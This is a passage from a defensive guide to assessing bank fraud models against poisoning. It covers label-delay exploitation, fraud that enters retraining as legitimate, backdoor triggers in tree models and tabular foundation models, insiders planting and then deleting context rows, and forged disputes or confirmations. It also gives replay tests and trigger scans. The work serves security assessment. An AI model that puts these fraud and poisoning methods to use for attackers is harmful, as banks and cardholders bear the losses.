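An attacker can make this worse by concentrating on the segments where labels arrive slowest. He needs no access to the model, only a rough idea of which payments take longest to dispute. Dhama's examples are cross-border payments, merchant categories with unreliable dispute data, and issuers that report poorly. The proof covers a worst-case attacker, and Dhama relies on practitioners' experience to claim that organised fraudsters behave this way.

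Attackers benefit from delayed labels mainly by reusing a method. A thief who loses his card after one decline gains little from a late label on that card, but the same method will keep working on other cards until the bank retrains. The assessor should therefore list the delay next to the attack success rate for each segment, because a segment with a moderate success rate and a four-month delay may lose more money than one that is easy to evade but quick to correct.

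### What delay does to accuracy

Amekoe and colleagues tested the effect of label delay using five artificial data streams of a million records each, in which the relationship between the inputs and the class changed over time. They delayed the labels by an average of up to 70,000 records. Delay slowed the models' recovery after a change and lowered overall performance, but it made little difference when the change was mild. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, also found that accuracy fell as delays grew.

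The delays in the experiments by Amekoe and colleagues varied less than their description suggests. The researchers drew the delays from a Poisson distribution, which has little relative spread when its average is large. With an average of 70,000 records, nearly every delay is within 1,000 records of the average. A real bank gets some labels after a day and others after months, so we can learn little from these experiments about the effect of a long tail.

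On the real bank transfers, they compared ways of updating the model over eight months. Fewer than 0.1% of the records were fraudulent.

| Model and updating | Average PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, trained once on three months of data | 0.199 |
| XGBoost, retrained monthly on the latest month | 0.192 |
| XGBoost, retrained monthly on the latest three months | 0.234 |
| Adaptive random forest, updated as each label arrives | 0.142 |

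The adaptive forest did worst, even though it could use fraud labels within days while the retrained XGBoost models had to wait for a full month's labels. Early labels alone were therefore not enough, but the models differ in too many other ways to conclude that early labels are worthless. Retraining on a single month did no better than never retraining, probably because a month contained only about 500 frauds. In March, the model that was never retrained scored 0.338 and the one trained on the latest three months scored 0.320, which suggests that older fraud patterns had returned. The experiment had no version with immediate labels, so it can't show how much the delay itself hurt performance.

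Ceschin and colleagues found a much larger effect in a simulation with Android apps. A model that updated itself continuously and used a detector to spot changes in the data lost about half its precision when labels arrived one day late. The delay did less harm without the detector, but the harm was still severe. Antivirus products needed 19 days to detect most threats, so a one-day delay is short. A bank shouldn't expect the same loss, because roughly 18% of the apps in the collection were malicious and the model depended on a constant supply of new labels.

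None of these experiments included an attacker who chose his targets according to the delay.

### Estimating the exposure

A bank can turn its label delay into a rough estimate of the cost of an undetected evasion. Suppose labels take 45 days to arrive. If the bank retrains weekly, a label that arrives at a random time waits an average of 3.5 days for the next training run. Testing and releasing the new model takes another 2 days, which gives a total of

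45 + 3.5 + 2 = 50.5 days.

If 50 frauds worth €100 each succeed every day, the attack gets 2,525 frauds through, for a total of €252,500. The daily number should come from past fraud campaigns, or from the approval rate in the evasion tests multiplied by a plausible number of daily attempts. Retraining daily would save only 3 days, or €15,000, so this bank would gain more from getting reports sooner.

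The estimate assumes that every label takes 45 days, but many can arrive sooner even if the average is 45 days, and the distribution of delays can matter more than the average. Suppose the bank needs 100 labelled examples before a new model recognises the attack. If every report took exactly 45 days, the bank would have them after 47 days. If the average were the same but each outstanding report had the same chance of arriving each day, it would have about 100 after 14 days. Adding the 5.5 days for retraining and release gives 19.5 days and a loss of €97,500. If a third of the frauds also went unreported, the total would rise to about 23 days and €115,000.

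The calculation leaves out any money the bank recovers and anything else that could stop the attack, such as a new blocking rule or an investigator who spots a pattern. It also leaves out the cost of genuine payments that the new model declines by mistake, and later harm from undisputed frauds that enter the training data as genuine. Losses could be higher if an attacker whose method works commits well over 50 frauds a day, if the new model catches only some of the attack, or if the attacker finds another variation and restarts the delay.

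## Testing poisoning through routine retraining

An unreported fraud can evade one model and then end up in the training data for the next, as in the earlier stolen-card example. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data or the labels.

### How an undetected fraud becomes a training example

The loop has four steps.

1. The attacker submits a fraud that the current model scores below the threshold, and the bank approves it.
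2. Nobody reports the fraud before the bank assembles its next training set, so the bank labels it legitimate.
3. The new model learns from the record and may give similar payments a lower score.
4. The attacker submits more payments of the same kind, perhaps for larger amounts.

A tree model's score for a group of similar payments depends roughly on the share of them labelled as fraud. Suppose 40 training payments resemble the stolen-card purchase at the electronics shop, and 10 of them, or 25%, are labelled as fraud. If 20 undetected frauds join the group labelled as legitimate, the share labelled as fraud falls to 10 in 60, or 17%, although the true share of fraud has risen to 50%. In a group of 40,000 payments, the same 20 records would make no noticeable difference.

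*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, lists frauds that look benign as one way to shift the decision boundary of fraud and money-laundering models. Malware detectors have the same weakness. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes attackers hiding evasive samples in the training set.

Researchers usually treat each poisoned record as a cost to the attacker, but here the attacker can profit from them. At the earlier prices of €20 per attempt and €100 per approval, a thief with a 30% approval rate spends €67 on attempts for each approved fraud, so he makes €33 on every wrong label he plants. This weakens the argument that outsiders could never afford to inject enough payments, although the supply of cards still limits them.

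### Two months of attacks on an Italian bank's transfers

Paladini and colleagues tested the loop on real transfers that 58,504 customers made between October 2014 and February 2015. They had few real frauds, so they added synthetic ones until about 1% of the 475,767 transfers were fraudulent. They then simulated an attack over the last two months of the data against six detectors that retrained every one or two weeks.

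The attacker picks 30 victims at random and reads their past transfers. In each round, he drafts transfers whose times and amounts match the victim's habits, and scores them on a surrogate model. If the surrogate flags a draft, he lowers the amount and tries again, or drops the draft when the amount is too small to be worth stealing. He submits the drafts that pass. If the bank's detector flags one, the bank freezes the account and he loses that victim. Otherwise the transfer enters the training data labeled as legitimate, and he waits for the bank to retrain before he starts the next round.

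The attacker follows a conservative, medium or greedy strategy, raising the amount by at least 20%, 30% or 40% respectively from one round to the next. The table gives the range of results across these strategies when the bank retrained every two weeks. Each result is an average of three simulations. "Limited knowledge" covers both the black-box and the grey-box attacker.

| Detector | Legitimate transfers flagged | Stolen, limited knowledge | Victims protected, limited knowledge | Stolen, full knowledge |
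|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 7.3% | €41,995–105,473 | 84–91% | €265,448–347,093 |
| Random forest plus anomaly detector | 9.4% | €46,622–62,549 | 83–90% | €213,026–327,907 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €117,235–264,530 | 62–77% | €362,870–468,046 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €217,882–310,000 | 54–80% | €461,355–555,422 |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | €187,034–349,876 | 57–67% | €835,888–1,029,231 |
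| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €188,065–388,342 | 53–70% | €362,366–871,092 |

When the attacker had limited knowledge, his surrogate model rejected about nine in ten of his draft transfers, and between 49% and 83% of those he submitted got past the bank. As in the 2020 evasion study, the bank never caught an attacker with full knowledge.

The two detectors that lost the least money to an attacker with limited knowledge also flagged legitimate transfers most often, so some of their resistance may come from flagging more transfers in general. Even the detector with the fewest false alarms flagged about as many legitimate transfers as the forest that FRAUD-RLA attacked, so a real bank would probably use a higher threshold here too.

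The published poisoning rates appear under a heading that multiplies them by 10⁻⁴, so a listed value of 135.20% means 0.0135%. Across all detectors and attackers, the actual rates range from about 0.011% to 0.043% of transfers. Each simulation had between 55 and 203 frauds labelled as legitimate, alongside about 4,850 other frauds.

The frauds the bank caught also entered the data, with the correct label. When a greedy black-box attacker targeted the random forest, the detector caught slightly more of the attacker's transfers than it missed, so retraining gave that model at least as many correctly labeled examples of the attack as mislabeled ones.

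### Did retraining cause the growing thefts?

The amount stolen from all victims grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week when the attacker had limited knowledge. Each retraining may have made the detector more tolerant, but the experiment doesn't separate this from three other explanations.

The attacker uses the most obvious strategy, which is to steal more each round. If he steals €1,000 in the first round and raises the amount by 40% each time, he steals €1,400, €1,960 and €2,744 in the next three rounds. He can do this even against a model that never changes, as long as the transfers keep passing.

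When the detector catches an attack, the bank freezes the victim's account and the victim drops out, so those who remain are also the ones the detector protects badly. In 34 of the 36 combinations of detector, strategy and limited knowledge, the median detection came within 14 days of the start of the attack. Most of the victims who dropped out therefore did so before fortnightly retraining could have had much effect.

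Finally, undetected frauds change the victim's history. The detectors computed their aggregated features from all past transfers except known frauds. In the earlier example, a €900 theft raised the victim's 30-day average from €200 to €375. A second €900 transfer is then less unusual relative to that average, even if the model has not been retrained.

Paladini and colleagues do not report running the same attack against a frozen model, which they would have needed to do to isolate the effect of retraining. The closest evidence is their comparison of weekly and fortnightly retraining, in which the schedule made little difference to the thefts. If wrong labels were the main cause, weekly retraining should help the attacker, because the model would learn from those labels sooner. But the same frauds enter the data under both schedules, only a few days apart, so the comparison is weak evidence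 against a large effect of retraining.

The neural network was an exception. Against an attacker with full knowledge, it lost between €728,843 and €913,697 with weekly retraining, far more than with fortnightly retraining. Even this result doesn't settle the question, because the attacker waits for each retraining before starting a new round, so weekly retraining probably gave him about twice as many opportunities to raise the amounts.

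The experiment shows that a patient attacker can steal a lot when the detector retrains on its own mistakes, but how much the retraining contributed is unknown. Each simulation had at most about 200 wrong labels, so escalation and altered histories could plausibly explain most of the growth.

The amounts stolen are probably also overstated, because only the detector can reveal a fraud in this experiment. Paladini and colleagues consider this realistic because, they argue, bank staff usually review only flagged transfers. But customers can also report fraud. In the most expensive attack, about 167 transfers got through at an average of €6,150 each, and few account holders would overlook a loss of that size for two months. In the training data, the assumption amounts to an unlimited label delay for any fraud the detector misses.

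### How many wrong labels build up

With a finite delay, the bank corrects some of the wrong labels while the attack continues. Suppose 10 frauds a day go undetected. Two thirds of them lead to a report, which takes 60 days, and nobody ever reports the other third. The number of frauds labelled legitimate after t days is then

wrong(t) = n · r · D + n · (1 − r) · t, for t ≥ D,

where n is the number of undetected frauds per day, r is the share that someone eventually reports, and D is the delay. The first term counts the frauds that await correction, and stays at 10 × ⅔ × 60 = 400. The second counts the frauds that nobody will report, and keeps growing.

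| Day | Awaiting correction | Never corrected | Total wrong | Corrected to fraud | Wrong if nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 400 | 200 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| 120 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 180 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,800 |
| 240 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 360 | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 3,600 |

If the delays vary around an average of 60 days, the number awaiting correction still approaches 400, but more slowly. If every outstanding report had the same chance of arriving each day, the number would be about 380 on day 180.

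For the first 60 days, the finite delay helps the attacker as much as the unlimited one, because every label is wrong. After that, the bank also gets correctly labeled examples of the attack, and from day 240 they outnumber the mislabeled ones. An attack that works through retraining is therefore most dangerous early on, or when it uses types of fraud that people rarely report.

Faster reporting reduces temporary label errors, while more complete reporting reduces permanent ones. Halving the delay to 30 days would cut the number of wrong labels on day 180 from 1,000 to 800, as would raising the reporting rate from two thirds to five sixths. After that, the higher reporting rate would leave fewer wrong labels than the shorter delay because it slows the growth of permanent errors.

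The table assumes that the bank treats every undisputed payment as legitimate from the first day. If the bank waited 30 days before using those labels, the training data would contain 700 wrong labels on day 180. The calculation also holds the number of undetected frauds constant, although retraining could raise or lower it.

### Detectors that learn from what they accept

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) offers some theoretical guidance on how far an attacker can push a model in this way. It analyses a simple detector that averages past data points, accepts any new point within a distance r of that average, and then updates the average with the points it accepted. The attacker places each point at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest his goal, to drag the average towards that goal.

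The speed of this attack depends on how many past points the detector keeps. If it keeps a fixed number, n, each attack point moves the average by 1/n of the radius, so i points move it by i/n radii. If it starts with n points and discards none, each new point counts for less than the one before, and the total movement is at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. With n = 1,000, an attacker needs 2,000 points to move the average by two radii in the first case, and at least 6,389 in the second. But a detector that never discards points also adapts poorly when honest behaviour changes.

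These figures assume that all new data comes from the attacker. If he supplies only a share ν, honest points keep pulling the average back, and the expected movement can never exceed

ν / (1 − ν)

radii, however long he continues. The highest poisoning rate in the Italian experiment, 0.043%, would move such an average by only 0.0004 radii.

The limit doesn't apply directly to fraud classifiers, which work differently from this detector. It fits a customer's aggregated features better, because a 30-day average covers a limited period and excludes known frauds. Suppose a rule accepts any transfer within a radius of €200 around a customer's average. If the customer makes 18 transfers a month and an attacker adds five, the limit is 5/18 ≈ 0.28 radii, so the attacker can raise the average by about €56. The attacker's share of one customer's history is hundreds of times their share of the bank's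 training data, which is another reason to test the two effects separately.

Experiments on slow poisoning have produced mixed results. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) attacked a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic across a US research network. The attacker added junk traffic during the training week so that the detector would later miss an attempt to flood the network. The detector missed 4% of these floods after training on clean data, and 24% after the attacker added an average of 10% more traffic to the targeted links. When the attacker instead increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, the detector missed half of the floods.

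Unlike the bank experiment, this one compared the poisoned detector with a clean one, so it gives better evidence that training on the attacker's data caused the errors. But the detector used no labels, so it could not learn from a late report.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found much more resistance in autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal signals and raise an alert when a signal differs too much from their prediction. On an artificial wave, the attacker could teach the model to accept small distortions, but larger ones always triggered an alert, either on the poisoned input or on a clean sample set aside for checking. A payment model that learns to accept one type of fraud may perform the same on a general sample, so a bank's clean sample needs to include frauds that resemble the attack.

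### What changes when the learner updates continuously

Other researchers study online learners, which update after every record or small batch instead of retraining periodically. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) let an attacker alter a limited number of training examples in a stream. Attackers who took the order of the examples into account did significantly more damage than those who ignored it. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) removed the attacker's knowledge of future data. Their attacker watches the model change and plans several steps ahead, weighing the effort of each alteration against its effect on the model.

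An attacker may not need to plan ahead. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) found that an attacker who considers only the next update can do nearly as well as one who knows all the future data. It also found that as the attack gets stronger, a model's accuracy stays high until a threshold and then collapses.

Their analysis of linear models suggests that small batches are more vulnerable to such a short-sighted attacker. With the penalty for changing labels fixed at one value, the attacker moves the model 75% of the way to his target if it learns from one record at a time, 55% if it learns from ten, and 50% if the batches are very large. A bank that updates its model as each label arrives may therefore be more vulnerable than one that retrains monthly on millions of payments.

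An attack can also build up without visible damage. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier, then altered its data for 1,000 updates while keeping its accuracy roughly constant. One further batch, which was clean, cut accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%, so monitoring accuracy would have left no time to respond. Without the 1,000 altered updates, a single poisoned batch cut accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

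Most of these attacks rely on powers that a payment fraudster lacks.

| Study | What the attacker can do | Why it doesn't fit a payment fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Chaudhuri | See the whole data stream and alter chosen examples | He can't see or change other people's payments |
| Zhang and colleagues | Watch the model and alter each record just before it learns from it | He can't see the model, and its labels may take weeks to arrive |
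| Margiotta and colleagues | Change the labels directly | The bank sets the labels, and he can only hope that nobody complains |
| Pang and colleagues | Use the model's gradients to prepare it for a later batch | He has no access to gradients, and tree models have no useful ones |

The most important difference is timing, because these online learners treat each label as final and update at once, whereas a bank can change a label from legitimate to fraud months later. If the bank then trains a new model from scratch on the corrected data, the old error disappears. An online learner that has already trained on the wrong label may keep some of its effect. Training from scratch also removes most of the advantage an attacker gains by placing records in a particular order, although some of it remains if the bank gives recent payments more weight.

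### A replay test

A bank can measure the loop by replaying its own past with simulated frauds added.

1. **Rebuild the past labels.** Choose about a year of payments for which the bank saved the date of every label change. For each retraining date, reconstruct the labels that the bank had on that day.
2. **Insert the attack.** Take feasible frauds that succeeded in the evasion tests and add them to the raw payments, at a daily rate that the attacker in the threat table could achieve. Run the bank's own aggregation code, and score each fraud with the model in use on that day.
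3. **Delay the labels.** Label each approved fraud as legitimate whenever the bank would have done so. Draw the date of its report from the delay curve for that segment, and leave a realistic share unreported. Treat declined frauds as the bank treats real declines.
4. **Retrain.** Follow the bank's actual schedule, including its usual method of setting the threshold.
5. **Score a fixed set of test frauds.** These should resemble the attack but never enter the training data. Their amounts and aggregated features stay the same throughout, so escalation and altered histories can't affect the result. Score a fixed set of genuine payments too, to measure false alarms.

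The bank then repeats the replay with different treatments of the inserted frauds. The results below are invented.

| Replay | How the inserted frauds enter training | Test frauds approved after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The bank never retrains | 300 of 1,000 |
| Clean retraining | The bank leaves them out | 320 of 1,000 |
| Realistic retraining | Labels arrive late or never | 410 of 1,000 |
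| Perfect labels | Each has a fraud label immediately | 120 of 1,000 |

The effect of poisoning is the difference between realistic and clean retraining, here 90 frauds or 9 percentage points. Realistic retraining differs from the frozen model by 11 points, but 2 of those come from ordinary changes in the data. The 29-point gap between realistic retraining and retraining with perfect labels also includes what the model could have learned from correctly labeled examples.

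The model from realistic retraining could also approve fewer test frauds than the model from clean retraining. The corrected labels would then be affecting the model more than the wrong ones, and retraining would be making the attack less effective. This becomes more likely as an attack continues, so the bank should record the result after every retraining, not only at the end. It should also repeat each replay with several random seeds, because a single difference of 9 points isn't convincing if the approval rate varies by 5 points between seeds.

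The assessor can measure the effect of altered histories by scoring a second fraud against the same victim with and without the first fraud in the victim's history, using the same model both times.

The bank should then strengthen the attack in three ways. It can multiply the number of frauds until the approval rate rises by a chosen amount, such as 5 points, and ask whether any attacker could get that many approved. It can put all the frauds in one small segment, where each wrong label has more influence. It can also lengthen the delay before labels arrive. In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the attacker interferes only with the timing of rewards, by delaying, reordering or dropping them. A dishonest merchant could similarly delay a bank's labels by repeatedly promising refunds to persuade customers to put off their disputes.

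The Italian experiment assumed that no reports ever arrive, and the bank can run a replay under the same assumption. If a plausible number of frauds barely changes the approval rate even then, the bank has little reason to worry about this kind of poisoning and can concentrate on evasion.

A bank that overwrote its old labels can still run an approximate test by using a delay curve to assign report dates to its settled fraud labels. The result will be less reliable if the curve comes from a different period, or if frauds that resemble the attack are usually reported later than others in the same segment.

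## Testing for planted triggers and forged labels

The attackers in the previous section could only submit payments and hope that nobody reported them. A company that sells data to the bank, an employee who records outcomes or a contractor who trains the model could plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a record contains a particular trigger pattern. Customers have less influence over the model, but their reports become labels, and some of those reports may be false.

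| Attacker | Training rows | Labels | Later records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The rows it supplies | Sets them if it sells labelled data | Needs an accomplice who submits records |
| Insider who records cases | The cases he handles | Sets them | Can submit an application of his own |
| Outsourced trainer | All of them, plus the training code | Sets them | Needs an accomplice |
| Customer | His own payments | Influences them by disputing, confirming or keeping quiet | Submits them as usual |

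A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if somebody can put the trigger on a later record, so the last column matters as much as the others.

### How a model learns a trigger

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds a trigger to fraudulent records, such as a payment of €149.37 at an electronics shop between 4 and 5 a.m., and labels the records legitimate. Gradient-boosted trees learn this pattern through ordinary training. The first trees give the records high fraud scores because everything else about them looks fraudulent. Later trees can efficiently correct the resulting errors against the forged labels by splitting on the amount, shop and hour.

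In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to records that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. The model already gives most legitimate payments low scores, so it has little error left to reduce by learning the trigger. The attack therefore usually takes more records than one with forged labels, and it works better when the attacker adds the trigger to legitimate records that look suspicious.

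A fraudster who holds several cards and runs a shop could create such records by buying from himself. The bank would label the payments correctly and no later report would change those labels, so waiting for mature labels does not defend against this attack.

### Triggers made of numbers

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested backdoor attacks on three neural networks built for tables, then repeated them on XGBoost and a fourth network. One of their public datasets contained loan data.

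| Trigger | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One to three fields set 10% above the recorded range | Changed | Near 100% in most cases, usually with 1% of rows poisoned or less |
| The three most important fields, each at its most common value | Changed | Near 100% in most cases, with up to 3% poisoned |
| One field set above the recorded range | Kept | Above 90% in most cases, but the attack often needed more poisoned rows |

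Accuracy on clean records barely changed from its normal level of about 67% on the loans and 99% on a set of astronomical observations, so a bank that checked only accuracy would not have noticed anything wrong.

A simple range check would stop the first and third triggers. The second is harder to catch because each value is common on its own. But Pleiter and colleagues chose combinations that appeared in no clean record, and a combination may be missing because it is impossible. One of their loan triggers used the sub-grade, which a borrower couldn't set because the lender normally assigns it.

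Poisoning percentages are also a poor measure of the attacker's effort. On a dataset of forest types, one network learned a trigger from 37 mislabelled rows, or 0.01% of its training data. The clean-label version took 121 rows. For a bank's model trained on 30 million payments, the dirty-label attack would take 3,000 records if it needed the same share of the data, but only 37 if it needed the same number of rows. The experiment doesn't show which estimate is closer.

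### Triggers that include categories

Gradient methods can't nudge a category such as "married" by a small amount. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, avoid this by converting each category into a number based on how often it occurs:

r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Here c is the category's count and c_max is the count of the most common category in that field. If four categories occur 50, 50, 30 and 20 times, they become 0, 0, 0.41 and 0.61, and a small offset then changes the second 0 to 0.01 to break the tie. The attack then has four steps.

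1. The attacker trains his own neural network on the converted data.
2. Gradient descent finds one list of changes, δ, that pushes records towards the target class when added to them. A penalty keeps the altered records close to the most common values.
3. The attacker adds δ to a sample of records, keeps each number within its observed range and rounds each category to the nearest real one.
4. He gives these records the target label and converts the data back to its original form.

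The same δ has different effects on different records. A change of 0.2 turns the third category above into the fourth, but leaves the fourth unchanged because it is the last.

The best-known XGBoost result comes from a model that uses US census records to predict whether a person has a high income. Tajalli and colleagues built the trigger on a neural network and poisoned 1% of the training rows, about 260 records. XGBoost then put 98.5% of triggered records in the high-income class, or 99.1% in the low-income class when that was the target. Accuracy on clean records stayed at about 85%.

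A simpler attack worked as well as CatBack's elaborate trigger against XGBoost. With 2% of the rows poisoned, putting random valid values in about 8% of the fields succeeded 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.51% for CatBack. The common-value trigger from the earlier study succeeded only 18.6% of the time. XGBoost apparently learns many consistent patterns easily if they stand out from the ordinary data.

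The results on the 2013 European card payments need more caution. At 1% poisoning, XGBoost classified 99.87% of triggered records as legitimate. But 99.8% of the payments in the dataset are legitimate, and the definition of success doesn't exclude records that already belong to the target class. If the test included them, a model with no backdoor would have scored about the same. When the target label was fraud, XGBoost classified 99.93% of triggered records as fraud, which is better evidence of a backdoor.

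CatBack also designs its trigger to fool a clean network, so some of its success could be ordinary evasion that needs no poisoning. Pleiter and colleagues saw this on a physics dataset, where the common-value trigger made a clean model predict the target class in most cases. An assessor should always apply the trigger to an unpoisoned model too, and measure the backdoor's effect as the difference between the success rates on the poisoned and unpoisoned models.

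Rounding makes each category valid but doesn't enforce relationships between fields. The census trigger could change the race and relationship fields, so it might produce a record of a husband who has never married. The attacker also had the whole training set and could relabel rows, which fits a contractor or data supplier rather than a customer. When the attacker was limited to 10% of the data, the success rate against XGBoost on the census records fell only to 95.4%, with 2% of rows poisoned.

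### Clean-label attacks on malware detectors

A clean-label attack is more realistic in malware detection, where security companies train on files that anyone can upload to shared platforms and antivirus engines set the labels. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that puts a trigger in harmless files, which keep their correct labels, and later puts the same trigger in malware.

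Severi and colleagues targeted LightGBM, another version of gradient-boosted trees, trained on 600,000 Windows files. With 6,000 poisoned files and a trigger of eight features, the model caught fewer than 3% of the triggered malware samples it had previously caught. This attacker could set any feature, but the tool the researchers built to alter real files without breaking them could control only 17 of the 2,351 features. An attacker who was limited to those features and could only query the model got about 55% of the malware through with the same number of poisoned files. Some of that drop came from the attacker's poorer knowledge of the model, but the drop still shows how much a feasibility check can change the result.

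In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) kept the trigger's features fixed and varied their values. They also ran Isolation Forest, which flags rows that are easy to separate from the rest. Their results are for LightGBM with 1% of rows poisoned, before any flagged rows were removed.

| Trigger values | Malware that got through | Poisoned rows flagged |
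|---|---|---|
| Rarest values in the data | 97.9% | 100% |
| 95th percentile of each feature | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Values that occur together in harmless files | 86.9% | 0% |

A trigger that the scan misses succeeds almost as often as one it catches. The choice of files to poison matters more than the choice of trigger. The attacks in the table poisoned harmless files that resemble malware. On a newer dataset, the rare-value trigger succeeded 99.1% of the time with such files but only 15.7% with random harmless ones. Utomo and colleagues changed feature values without building actual files, so the attacks may succeed less often with real malware.

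### Poisoning the context of a foundation model

An attacker can poison the example rows in a tabular foundation model's context without waiting for training. Nassiri and colleagues gave two such models a context of 2,000 network records, ten of which carried a trigger and a false "benign" label. On one dataset, TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of triggered malicious records as benign and TabICL classified 99.7% as benign, with almost no loss of accuracy on other records.

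The trigger set its fields to ten standard deviations above their average, which can be a possible value for some fields but not for others. If payments average €60 with a standard deviation of €100, the trigger value is a payment of €1,060, which is possible. If the hour of day averages 14 with a standard deviation of 5, the trigger value is 64, which is not a valid hour.

A weaker attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context. Filling up to 20% of the context with the rows closest to the opposite class did no systematic harm. Nassiri and colleagues tried only this selection method, so another might do more harm.

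Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost on clean data, so it could not have learned the trigger. It let no triggered records through, but this doesn't show that it resists backdoors. The census experiment shows how XGBoost behaves when trained on poisoned rows.

An attacker who wants to change a single decision doesn't need a trigger. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, replaced a random context row with an exact copy of the record to be classified, but with the wrong label. Across 30 datasets, one copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%. Copies with the correct label reversed almost none, and performance on other records hardly changed. When Alparslan instead trained models on the same rows, one copy reversed 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions, 52% of a CatBoost boosted-tree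 model's, and 1.8% of a logistic regression's.

Results vary widely around these averages. On one credit dataset, one copy reversed only 3% of TabICL's predictions and 15% of TabPFN's, although three copies reversed 90% and 73%. On the European card payments, one copy reversed 55% and 63%, but only 5 of the 30 target payments were fraudulent, so those figures mostly show that an attacker can get genuine payments declined.

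A card thief would struggle to use this attack. He doesn't write the labels, and he can't copy a record exactly by repeating a payment, because that changes the card's 24-hour count and total. The attack suits an insider who records loan outcomes and applies for a loan himself.

### Label delay when the context changes daily

Alparslan distinguishes a frozen context, which the operator sets once, from a live context, which the model reads from a table that people keep updating. Poisoning a frozen context is much like poisoning a training set, but a live context changes the timing for both the attacker and the defender.

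Suppose a false label stays in the database for three days before someone corrects it. If the bank retrains monthly, the label has about a 10% chance of being there when the bank copies the data. If it is, the error stays in the model for a month. If the bank refreshes its context daily, the false label will almost certainly take effect, but only for about three days. The average exposure is three days in both cases.

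The attacker prefers the daily refresh because he can choose which days his planted row is in the context. An insider can add a row today, submit his application tomorrow and delete the row the day after. Monthly retraining would preserve the evidence in the archived training set, but with a live context it disappears unless the bank logs the rows used for each prediction.

A daily refresh corrects honest mistakes only a little sooner than weekly retraining. In the earlier example, where reports took 45 days, a correction reached the model after 50.5 days with weekly retraining. With a daily refresh it would take about 45.5, because the bank still has to wait for the report. If the bank adds undisputed payments to the context the next day, an unnoticed fraud is used as a "legitimate" example almost at once. The bank can prevent this by holding those payments back until their labels mature,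 but then its newest legitimate examples are a month or more old.

### Forged reports

Someone who can't edit the bank's data may still be able to create a false label by disputing a genuine purchase, which labels it as fraud. Many customers who do this only want their money back, but false disputes could also be used to harm a shop. If a shop has 2,000 payments a month, 4 of them fraudulent, and a rival's accomplices dispute 20 genuine ones, the recorded fraud rate rises from 0.2% to 1.2%, and the next model may start declining the shop's customers. The shop can contest the disputes, but the corrections arrive after the false labels.

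A payment fraudster wants his fraudulent payments labeled legitimate. Some banks message the cardholder to confirm a suspicious payment. A criminal with malware on the cardholder's phone might answer the message himself, giving the bank a false "legitimate" label within minutes. The bank may trust that confirmation more than silence from the cardholder, so it should record the two separately.

Network operators face a similar problem with abuse reports. If anyone can report an address as a source of attacks, a group can submit many reports about a harmless one. The number of reports is then a poor test of whether the label is true, since one person may control several accounts.

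AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a case in which someone used a code-altering tool to produce many variants of one ransomware file on VirusTotal, a platform where users upload files for antivirus scanning. The variants didn't always run, but they were still labeled as the same ransomware family. *added VirusTotal case-study*, a note based on a report from McAfee's Christiaan Beek, adds that several vendors began to apply that label even though most of the files wouldn't run, and that the files poisoned the data used to identify the family. The case is good evidence that outsiders can get wrong verdicts into shared data, but it includes no measurement of lost accuracy. The antivirus engines' verdicts also weren't independent if some vendors relied on those of others.

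### Scanning for triggers

A scan of the training data can find crude triggers, but finding none is weak evidence that the data is clean. In the malware experiment, the scan found every row with the rarest values. In the census data, it missed all 520 of CatBack's poisoned rows and flagged 520 genuine rows instead.

A scan of the model applies candidate triggers to known frauds and counts how many then pass. With 50 fields and 20 possible values for each, a three-field trigger can take about 157 million forms. If the threat table shows that the attacker can set only five fields, the number falls to 80,000, which is manageable. The scan should set raw fields and rerun the aggregation code, as in the evasion tests.

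Pleiter and colleagues found that scans for planted triggers raise false alarms on tables, because changing one important field can push even a clean model towards a single class. The bank can reduce these false alarms by testing the same candidate triggers on a reference model trained without the suspect data.

| Candidate trigger | Frauds approved by the production model | Frauds approved by the reference model | Likely cause |
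|---|---|---|---|
| Amount below €5 | 90% | 88% | Ordinary evasion |
| €149.37, electronics shop, 4–5 a.m. | 93% | 12% | Planted trigger |

The bank should also plant its own trigger in a copy of the training data, using 10, 100 and then 1,000 feasible records, and test both dirty and clean labels. If its scans miss a trigger that the model has learned, the bank should not rely on those scans.

### Tracing labels to their source

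The bank should be able to find out who or what set each label, when, on what evidence, and what it replaced. An assessor can draw a random sample of 200 labels, plus more from small segments, and try to trace each one back to a dispute, investigation or supplier. Labels set by someone who could benefit from them need a second source.

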